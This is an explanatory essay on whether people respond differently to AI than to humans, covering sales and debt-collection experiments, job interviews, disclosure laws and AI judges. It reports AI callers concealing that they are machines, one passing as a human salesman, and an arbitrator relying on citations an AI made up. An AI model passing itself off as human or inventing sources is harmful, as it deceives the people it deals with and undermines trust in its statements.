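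The robots of 2023 were also much less capable than current AI, and a stiff delivery may have made them somewhat less credible. Worshippers might get used to a better robot. But if the problem is that the preacher doesn't believe in anything, improving its voice and gestures won't help. A human priest who reads out an AI's sermon could avoid this problem, provided he believes it.

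## Job interviews, sales calls and debt collection

As with preaching, success in selling, debt collection and job interviews depends on the other person, who has to buy, pay or talk. That person's attitude to machines can therefore affect the result. A seller loses the sale if the customer hangs up on a machine, whereas a poem labelled as AI-written stays the same even if readers think less of it. Companies also keep records, so researchers can study purchases, repayments and jobs instead of ratings.

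### Sales calls

The best-known experiment is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues. More than 6,200 customers received structured sales calls about renewing a loan from either a chatbot or a human, chosen at random. Chatbots that didn't reveal they were machines did as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

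This was a label experiment with real sales. Customers who were told they were talking to a bot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later in the call, and when customers had used AI before. The smaller drop among customers who had used AI suggests that people may object less as they get used to it, and far more people have used chatbots since 2019.

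Later tests have found smaller effects. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech made them over 5.6% more likely to respond, and this helped even when the chatbot disclosed what it was. The 11% isn't directly comparable with Luo's 80%, because it measures responses, not purchases. The drivers also had more reason to listen, since the platform finds them work.

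The newest result comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested a sales agent called Javo on 20 websites where human staff already answered customers by chat. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, so it has an interest in the result. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those who got Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who got a human. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a human. The comparison leaves out shoppers who saw the disclosure and decided not to type, so it could miss part of the aversion. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a loss anywhere near 80% among people who were already shopping.

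Without AI, many shoppers would have nobody to ask. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with 44,614 consumers who contacted an online retailer before buying. Some got a chatbot and others got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. According to Tannenbaum, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. A preference for human sellers protects few jobs if shops wouldn't have hired anyone to answer these questions.

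### Debt collection

AI callers did much worse at debt collection. A debt collector asks people to hand over money they would rather keep, while a seller offers the customer something.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers between 2021 and 2023. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Humans made all the calls about half of these debts, starting on the second day after the due date. AI made the calls about the other half until day 5, and then humans took over. The table shows how much less the lender had collected from the group that AI called first, as a share of the overdue payment. (The figures discount later payments slightly, because the lender could have lent the money out again.)

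| Days after the due date | Shortfall in the AI-first group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

A second comparison shows what happened when humans didn't take over. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI permanently, but gave slightly larger ones to humans by day 6. Borrowers just below and just above that cutoff were otherwise similar. The AI's shortfall on the small debts reached 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

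Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a human to get a promise. Borrowers also kept fewer of the promises they made to the AI. By the end of the day, those who had promised a human were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the AI, even though a promise to a human could be for the following day and a promise to the AI was for the same day.

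Some borrowers who promise to pay would have paid anyway, so it helps to compare them with borrowers who talked to the same kind of caller and promised nothing. Borrowers who promised a human were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day, compared with 13 points for those who promised an AI. A promise to an AI may therefore raise the chance of payment about half as much as a promise to a human. But borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised a human may have differed from those who promised an AI.

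The damage also lasted. Borrowers whom AI had called for just four days were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced employee also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with AI is uniquely damaging, though they can't rule out that an equally ineffective human would have done the same harm.

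This machine was bad at the job, so its worse results don't necessarily mean that borrowers don't feel bound by their word to a machine. It spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories. Its first conversations lasted 28 seconds on average, against 47 for humans. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds, which suggests that the problem was more what happened later in the call than an instant refusal to talk to a machine. Humans also waited less time between calls, but that explains only about 1.7 points of the 9-point gap on the second day. Calls to borrowers' relatives and colleagues don't explain the gap either, since it remained large after the lender stopped all such calls before day 5.

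Upgrades to the AI during the study raised what it collected in the first days by about 3 points. They didn't noticeably reduce the long-term damage, which is some evidence that the damage came from the caller being a machine rather than from its clumsiness. However, the upgraded versions were still clumsy. Today's language models can hold a much better conversation, although *Everyone is unique* (2026) found that most of them succeeded in fewer than 75% of negotiations with simulated borrowers. Simulated borrowers also can't feel ashamed, so these tests measure negotiating skill but not the effect of the caller being human. An experiment could separate the two by having the same modern AI call every borrower and telling only half of them that it was a machine.

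Even the clumsy AI was sometimes worth using. By the end of the year, its results on the smallest debts were statistically about level with those of human callers, after subtracting the callers' salaries. A lender may accept a less persuasive collector if it costs almost nothing per call.

### Job interviews

Job interviews are the main counterexample. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI spoke with applicants by phone and followed the same guide as the human recruiters. It told applicants immediately that it was an AI, and explained that a human would review the interview and make the decision.

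When the researchers asked the company's recruiters to forecast the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse than theirs, and only 15% expected it to lead to more job offers. The results were:

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

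Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those the AI had interviewed were still employed a month later, compared with 57% of the others. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a later version of the paper, also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. These results make it less likely that recruiters were just more lenient toward applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves, because the extra people they hired should then have been worse matches and left sooner.

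The AI seems to have done better because it was consistent. It covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, against 5.5 for humans, who more often cut an interview short after deciding the applicant was unsuitable. Applicants found the AI less natural but were just as willing to recommend the company to a friend. In a survey completed by only 14% of those invited, about 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI felt it had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by humans.

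Applicants who could choose picked the AI 78% of the time. This doesn't show that they liked machines better, because the AI could interview them immediately, while a human interview required an appointment. The AI also called applicants who were slow to choose and explained how it worked before asking what they preferred. Among those who applied in person, where saving time probably mattered less, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Even 69% is much higher than one would expect if people found it demeaning for a machine to question them.

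In 5% of the AI's interviews, the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Applicants who chose a human also had somewhat higher test scores, averaging 3.37 out of 6 for language against 3.14 for those who chose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains how employers can therefore treat the choice as a sign of ability. In a model by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi, employers who take the choice into account do better, but weaker applicants are worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. Once applicants know this, some may ask for a human just to look confident.

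The result may not extend far beyond this kind of work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian's view that voice AI currently suits jobs with many applicants and structured interviews. After the experiment ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at the study's partner, a subsidiary of the recruitment company's parent group. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. Many may have given up because it took 30 to 40 minutes.

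Unlike debtors, job applicants want the conversation to succeed, so they have good reason to answer fully whether a human or an AI asks the questions. The experiment also replaced only the interviewer. Applicants knew that a person would listen to the recording and make the decision, so they still had reason to impress a human.

### Why people might respond better to a human

Being human seems to help most when the performer wants something the other person would rather not give. This could have several causes, and more capable AI would remove some of them.

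Shame is probably the most durable. Most people think they ought to repay their debts, and they dislike letting another person see that they haven't. Choi and colleagues cite research in which people expected to feel less guilt about behaving unethically toward an AI. A more capable AI doesn't change this by itself, because the borrower still believes nobody is there to think less of him. He might start to feel judged by machines after years of talking to them. A lender could also provide a human witness cheaply, by telling borrowers an employee will listen to the recording.

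Reciprocity also depends on dealing with a person. Suppose Elena, a debt collector, gives Paul until Friday although her manager wants the money today. Paul may pay on Friday partly because she took a risk for him. The Chinese lender's AI also gave extensions until the end of the day, but it was following a script and had nothing to lose, and making it better at conversation wouldn't change that. Paul might still feel grateful to the lender, so a company that treated people generously could keep some of this effect without employing human collectors.

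Borrowers' fear of consequences should depend mainly on what the lender can do, and an AI can warn about late fees and credit records as well as a person can. A human call may be more alarming because it shows that the lender considers the debt worth paying someone to collect. But this advantage needn't last, since a lender can make an AI's warnings believable by acting on them every time. The alarm of a human call also doesn't explain the long-term damage very well, because borrowers whom AI called first later heard from humans for almost a year, which should have convinced them that the lender was serious.

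Trust is partly a judgment of competence. The customers in Luo's experiment wrongly thought disclosed bots knew less, although undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers. People can correct such mistakes with experience, but they may be slower to confide in a machine for other reasons. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked with two chatbots that used the same language. They revealed more to the one they believed was human. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, and people with something embarrassing to say may prefer the machine.

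People also have to believe that the other side will keep its word. A customer may wonder whether a chatbot's refund offer binds the company. Legal rulings can remove this doubt, as when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In a tough negotiation an AI could even be the more credible side, because nobody can embarrass it or tire it out. But in tests reported in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), language models made bigger concessions to debtors than human negotiators did.

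### When people can't tell

Shame and reciprocity depend on whether people believe they are dealing with a human, so an AI that passes for one can benefit from both. AI can already pass for a human in writing. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a harder test, in which judges talked with a person and an AI at the same time and had to pick the person. When the model GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, judges picked it over the person 73% of the time.

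The result extends beyond English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that judges in Finland would do better than chance, because an AI would struggle with the language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final answer was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges couldn't decide.

Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to recorded conversations were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% when one of the speakers was a machine. But those listeners knew they were taking a test, while someone who answers the phone at work usually isn't wondering whether the caller is human. In May 2026 a radio host in Brisbane talked for several minutes with a property salesman called "Daniel" before she realized he was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency*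 (2026).

Software may not help much in detecting AI. The best model in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) could tell a written conversation between two humans from one involving an AI about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With speech, the nine models tested in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45%, well below the human listeners. Detectors will improve, but AI voices will too.

Concealment also hurts the humans who do the same work. Suppose borrowers are ten percentage points more likely to pay a caller they know is human than one they know is an AI, and that this advantage is proportional to how likely they think the caller is to be human. If nobody can tell the difference and nine callers in ten are AIs, a sensible borrower gives each caller a 10% chance of being human. Every caller then has a one-point advantage over a known AI, so human collectors lose nine of their ten points.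 Choi and colleagues warn of an extreme version, in which people assume that all callers are AIs and become less cooperative with everyone.

### Duties to disclose

The first company to hide its use of AI gains the most, because people still expect a human. Luo's experiment shows how much a seller could lose by disclosing the AI, so few companies are likely to do so voluntarily. Several governments therefore require disclosure.

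The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act scheduled this duty for August 2026, with exceptions for some police uses and for cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. People must be told no later than their first interaction, which rules out disclosing later in the call, the tactic that reduced the loss of sales in Luo's experiment.

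US state laws are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned companies from using online bots that pretend to be human in order to deceive people into buying something. The law doesn't cover phone calls, and it applies only if the company intends to deceive. Utah requires businesses to admit that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks, and some licensed professionals have to disclose it without being asked. Maine's 2025 law applies when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

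A company can obey such laws and still keep much of the benefit of seeming human. One sentence at the start of a call may satisfy the rule, and then a warm voice with hesitations and filler words can make the listener forget the disclosure. Xu and colleagues' results with truck drivers suggest this works. The laws are also hard to enforce, because a regulator has to find out that a caller was a machine. Fraudsters, who gain most from passing as human, will ignore the law.

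### Proving that one is a person

Disclosure laws require machines to identify themselves, but they don't help a human caller prove that she isn't a machine breaking the law. Websites used to screen out machines with puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, that AI can now solve. Newer proposals depend on someone verifying in advance that the person is human.

One system, World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman cofounded, scans people's irises with a metal sphere and gives each person a single digital ID. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more general version called personhood credentials. A government or other trusted body would give each person one credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that she has a valid credential, without revealing her name or letting different websites link her accounts.

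These systems are good at limiting how many accounts one person can open but much less good at showing who is talking. A call center employee could present her own credential and then let an AI speak, and people short of money could rent theirs out. The issuer could refuse or cancel credentials, which would give it power over anyone who needs one to work or trade. People who lack documents or don't want their eyes scanned could be treated as machines. Spain and Kenya have ordered World to stop collecting biometric data, at least temporarily, over privacy concerns.

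Meeting in person is still the most convincing proof that someone is human. Choi and colleagues expect robots to remain easy to tell from people face to face for a long time, even after AI voices on the phone become indistinguishable from human ones. But a visit costs far more than a call. A lender might send someone to discuss a large business loan, but it would lose money by sending anyone to collect a $42 debt.

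## Judges, juries and the right to a human decision

The law determines who may judge a defendant, so a criminal court can't weigh whether human judges and jurors are worth the money in the way a lender can with human callers.

Jury service is the survey's example of an intrinsic human advantage. Courts call jurors more or less at random from the local population, not for their skill at the job. A court couldn't replace them with twelve retired judges, even if the judges reached the correct verdict more often, because part of the jury's purpose is to let ordinary members of the community, rather than officials, decide whether the state may punish one of them. A machine that was better at weighing evidence wouldn't serve that purpose either. In the United States, a jury can even acquit someone it believes is guilty, and it doesn't have to explain why.

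Judges are a harder case, since governments are supposed to choose them for their skill. Suppose Nadia sues her landlord over a €900 deposit. The law may require a human judge whatever she wants, or she may prefer one whether or not the law requires it. It may also be wrong for a machine to decide her case, even if the law allowed it and she asked for it.

### What European law guarantees

The best-known legal right to a human decision is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic rejection of an online loan application and of a job application. Criminal courts and the police come under a separate directive with a similar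 rule.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Many people therefore have a right to human intervention only after a machine has decided.

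The word "solely" could make the right almost useless, because a company could pay a clerk to click "approve" on whatever the computer recommended. European courts have made this harder. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the same year an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

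Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the outcome. It's harder to ensure that the reviewer uses that authority. Someone who checks 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably accept the computer's decision nearly every time.

The right itself may also change. AK Europa reports that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. But a compromise text from the Council of member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

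The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and it treats some uses in private dispute resolution the same way. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, reject their output and stop them. Courts that use these systems must have people with suitable training and authority oversee them.

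These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Steptoe gives the new date for this category of systems as December 2, 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will guarantee only that a judge can overrule an AI system. A judge could accept every draft the system wrote and still comply. The Act's preamble says that the final decision in court must remain a human one, but the preamble only helps courts interpret the Act and creates no duty by itself. The main barrier to AI judges is older national law. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to "the judges" without specifying that they must be human, which its drafters had no reason to do.

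### California's rules for employers and arbitrators

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that reserve decisions for humans. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the first stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, which no other US state had done. An employer may still rely primarily on the system if a human corroborates its output, so the worker gets a human check, which is less than a human decision. An employer that does this must notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision.

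The second law covers arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

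California's law goes further than Article 22 of the European rules, which is concerned with whether a human took part at all, because it forbids handing over even part of the decision. It is still hard to say whether an arbitrator has done so if she reads an AI's summary of the evidence, finds its draft ruling convincing and signs it. She made the final choice, but the AI had already selected the facts in the summary she relied on.

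### An AI arbitrator

The most prominent AI arbitrator is the American Arbitration Association's system for two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony, announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained it on its own past construction awards and on examples that experts had labeled.

Each side submits its documents, the AI summarizes them, and the parties correct anything it misunderstood. The AI then analyzes the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and revises it if necessary before signing the award. The association claims that this process takes 20–25% less time and costs 35–45% less than an ordinary documents-only arbitration, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

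Both parties have to consent, either in their original contract or after the dispute arises. This helps explain why the system had issued no awards by March 2026. Once a dispute begins, one company usually gains from delay, and either can refuse. A clause in the original contract avoids that problem but can make consent much less meaningful. The association expects to eventually move into consumer and employment disputes, where one side typically writes the contract and the other signs it without reading it.

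California's law may keep the system out of the state, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier version of the bill would. The law may also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton says a categorical state ban could be invalid for this reason. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had approved, but she also asks whether the act would require them to if both parties had agreed to that arrangement.

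A human's signature isn't always enough to make a decision valid. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award in a dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars between a care provider and a public health authority. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the human arbitrator had relied on court cases and legal scholarship that an AI had made up. The parties had properly appointed him and he had issued the award himself, but the court held that he had in effect handed over his authority by resting his reasoning on sources he hadn't checked. It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

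Under the ruling, using AI to draft the award would not have invalidated it if the arbitrator had verified the sources, or if the invented ones had been unimportant. Courts in the United States may be more lenient, since they generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award there. In 2025, a federal court in California dismissed for lack of jurisdiction a case involving an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT.

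As AI improves, this kind of protection will catch fewer cases. A judge can check whether a citation exists, but she has no comparable way to tell whether an arbitrator approved a sound draft without thinking about it.

### Whether people think AI judges are fair

People who think a court has treated them fairly are more likely to obey it, even if they lose. If they can't accept a machine's ruling as fair, that would be a practical reason to keep human judges, even if the law doesn't require them.

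*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, describes two experiments in which members of the public judged the fairness of legal proceedings. People thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge let the parties speak at a hearing, and when people could understand how it had reached its decision. In some comparisons, AI proceedings with these features seemed as fair as human proceedings without them.

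Surprisingly, people said they preferred a human more because they believed a human would consider the case thoroughly and get the answer right than because they thought a machine couldn't listen to a litigant or see things from her point of view. Marta preferred her accountant for the same kind of reason. The preference for human judges could disappear if people came to believe that AI judges made fewer mistakes. But the participants were evaluating other people's imaginary cases. Someone who has just lost custody of a child because of a machine's ruling may care much more that no person heard her.

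*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of concerns in a newer survey of 488 Germans, conducted in June 2025. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who consult AI tools about their rights, can't agree, and go to court, where another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge. They then rated how far they agreed that the benefits of such uses outweigh the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 for settling the dispute and 3.29 for giving legal advice, so respondents were slightly favorable to both, and no more worried about an AI in the judge's place than about one in the lawyer's.

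When asked about the risks of letting AI settle disputes, respondents most often mentioned errors, followed by the lack of a human element. Some comments about the human element concern performance, such as the complaint that an AI doesn't know whether someone is lying, and a better system might deal with them. Others are about who should have authority. One respondent was happy for an AI to help people settle out of court but thought that in court "it is ultimately the judge who must decide". A few respondents saw an advantage in not facing a human judge, because it would be less stressful.

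Respondents who thought AI recommendations were generally fair were more willing to accept the risks. Opinions about the fairness of German courts made no measurable difference, so support for AI doesn't seem to come mainly from people who have lost faith in human judges. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 11% of the variation.

The low stakes probably helped. Kieslich and colleagues cite another German survey, covering 71 uses of AI, in which people rated deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. Those people may have been thinking of criminal trials, whereas many would be glad to finish a rental dispute quickly.

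### Human and machine judges on the same cases

Whether people are right to expect better decisions from human judges is difficult to test, because most legal cases have no known correct answer.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the AI model GPT-4o an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges were influenced by the defendant but not by the precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had, and Posner and Saran couldn't get it to decide like the judges by changing its instructions.

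This could count in favor of either the machine or the judges. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as it stands will prefer the machine, while someone who thinks experienced judges know when a rule would produce an injustice may prefer the humans. But it's hard to defend treating one war criminal more leniently because he makes a better impression. GPT-4o is also now an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

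In their written reasons, the human judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's personal qualities, which had influenced their decisions. A judge's explanation can therefore be sincere and well argued but wrong about why she decided as she did.

Bail is easier to study because the decision depends largely on a prediction. A judge has to estimate whether a defendant will come back to court if released, and later events show whether the estimate was right. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several years of New York City cases. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. They had the program choose which of these to jail until as many people were jailed as under a strict judge, then compared the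 results with the strict judge's.

Simulations suggested that the program could have cut failures such as missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. These are estimates, not results from a working court, but the gains are large and came from a fairly simple program, less capable than current AI. They apply only to the predictive part of a judge's work, and not to decisions such as whether five years is the right sentence for a robbery, which no later event can confirm.

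### Why it might be wrong for a machine to judge

Only some of the philosophers who want human judges believe that humans judge more accurately. Susskind's test is whether an argument for human judges depends on results. Better AI could undermine only the arguments that do.

The most common argument for human judges is accountability. When a court sends a man to prison for five years, somebody ought to answer for the decision. A human judge has to face him, can feel shame and may lose her position for misconduct. A program has nothing to lose and can't be blamed in the same sense.

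This argument is partly about results, since people who have to answer for their decisions are likely to take more care. A machine that took care without being accountable would weaken that part. Human judges are also less accountable than the argument implies. In the United States, for example, people generally can't sue a judge over even a very bad ruling. They can appeal and read the judge's reasons, but a legal system could offer both for a machine's rulings too.

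The remaining argument is that punishment is something people do to another person, so a particular person should take responsibility for punishing Victor. The minister who bought the software is responsible for the policy but has never thought about Victor's case. On this view, a human who signs the sentence without real power to change it makes matters worse. Such a person takes the blame for a system they didn't control, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

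The philosopher John Tasioulas appeals instead to solidarity, which he argues exists when one human judges another because both have a rational nature and the opportunity to exercise it. The argument doesn't depend on the judge being accurate or even kind. A stern judge and the defendant she sentences can still both reason about what is right, and she treats him as someone who could have chosen differently.

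A critic could object that this bond has often given people little protection. Judges have enforced slavery and apartheid against people who shared their rational nature. Tasioulas could answer that those judges betrayed the solidarity they owed, and that they could not have betrayed it if it did not exist. A more awkward problem is that his argument depends on rationality rather than on being human. If a machine ever had a rational nature in the relevant sense, it could share this solidarity with the defendant, and he would need another reason to exclude it from judging.

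The third argument, which draws on Immanuel Kant, is that only rational creatures can exercise moral judgment and that machines merely imitate it. This may mean that a machine will eventually miss a reason for mercy that a person would notice, in a case unlike earlier ones. That is a prediction about results, which evidence could refute. Or it may mean that a machine's sentences wouldn't be judgments at all, even if they always matched a wise judge's. No experiment on sentencing could confirm or refute this second version, so it passes Susskind's test, but its defenders have to explain why the difference should matter to Victor if he would serve the same five years either way.

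Tasioulas also argues that human decisions are easier to explain, but the war-crimes experiment is evidence against this, since the judges' explanations left out what had influenced their decisions.

These arguments leave open whether the person being judged can give up the right to a human decision. If Nadia would rather have an AI's answer about her deposit this week than a judge's next year, she doesn't seem to wrong anyone by choosing it. Her landlord has to agree too, but the dispute concerns nobody else. Victor's case is different because the state punishes him in the public's name, so other citizens have some claim to decide who does that, even if Victor would prefer an AI.

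### The wrongs that human judges do

The main reply to all these arguments is that human judges also wrong people, by making mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that human courts convict 2% of innocent defendants and a machine would convict 0.1%. Out of 10,000 innocent defendants, the humans would convict 200 and the machine 10. Someone who insists on human judges purely for reasons of process has to justify the 190 additional wrongful convictions to the people imprisoned because of them.

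Defenders of process can answer that morality often forbids useful things. Most people would reject a policy of framing one innocent man to prevent a riot, even if it saved lives. But the comparison isn't exact, because here the innocent are the ones harmed by insisting on a human judge. An innocent defendant's strongest claim on a court is surely that it should not convict her, and her claim to a human judge is much weaker.

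Human judging can also be unfair as a process, whatever its results. The bail study's method worked only because some judges in the same city were much stricter than others. Two defendants with the same record and the same charge could be treated differently because of which judge was on duty. Anyone who values fair procedure for its own sake should object to that as well, and a single program applied to everyone would at least treat identical cases alike. But a biased program would repeat the same bias in every courtroom, and there would be no stricter or more lenient judges to compare it with, which would make the bias harder to detect.

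A court could avoid some of this conflict by requiring a human and a machine to agree before it convicts anyone. In the example above, at most 10 of the 10,000 innocent defendants would go to prison, and a person would still take responsibility for every conviction. More guilty people would go free, because either judge could acquit them by mistake. Their victims might object to a machine having the power to acquit, but defendants have much less reason to object to that than to a machine sending them to prison.

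## How much paid work human identity could preserve

Laws can require judges to be human whatever the cost, but judges are a tiny part of the workforce. If machines could do almost everything better, most people would keep their jobs only if somebody still wanted to pay for human work. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell disagree about how many jobs this demand would preserve. They debated it in writing and then, in June 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

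Their dispute is mostly about the labor share, the part of an economy's income that people earn by working. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. The labor share has been around 60% for a long time. Total pay can rise even if this share falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the labor share fell from 60% to 5%, workers would earn about eight times as much in total as they do now. But the owners of capital would receive 19 times as much as all workers together, and a few stars might earn most of the wages.

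### Work that remains even if nobody cares who does it

Even if nobody preferred humans, people could keep some work because of comparative advantage. Daniel Susskind explains it with the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi were also the world's fastest knitter. He would have an absolute advantage at both, but every hour he spent knitting would take an hour away from his very well-paid football. Slower knitters would give up far less, so they have the comparative advantage in knitting and should do it. Similarly, if machines beat people at everything, people might still keep the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest.

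Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or proofread 20 reports in an hour, while Lucia can draft one contract or proofread two reports. The AI gives up five contracts for each report it proofreads, and Lucia gives up only half a contract, so she should do the proofreading. But the AI could proofread her two reports in six minutes, so nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than six minutes of AI time costs. If AI time costs $50 an hour, she can earn at most $5 an hour, and if the price falls to $5, she can earn at most 50 cents.

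Korinek and Juelfs (2022) point out in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that trade theory, where the idea of comparative advantage comes from, doesn't settle this. Trade economists take a country's workers as given and ask how best to use them, but don't usually ask whether the workers' pay covers the cost of keeping them alive. Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant when the market wage falls below that cost. This could happen even in an economy that can't run without people. For example, if someone has to switch on the machines every morning, labor is essential, but a second worker adds almost nothing.

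In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to that of farm horses after the tractor. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something, but their work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

Cheaper goods would help Lucia, since her 50 cents might buy more than it does now. Trammell notes that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything, because people gain from trading with them. Similarly, Italians earn more by trading with other countries than they would if they were the only people in the world. He still thinks wages could fall to zero. Korinek and Juelfs expect wages to fall faster than the cost of living if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output. People need food, and growing it takes land and energy that machines could use too.

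Employers may also decide that hiring a person is too much trouble. Patel suggests that future production will suit AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agrees that one slow or unreliable human step could hold back the whole product. The delays from Lucia's proofreading might then outweigh the savings in computing.

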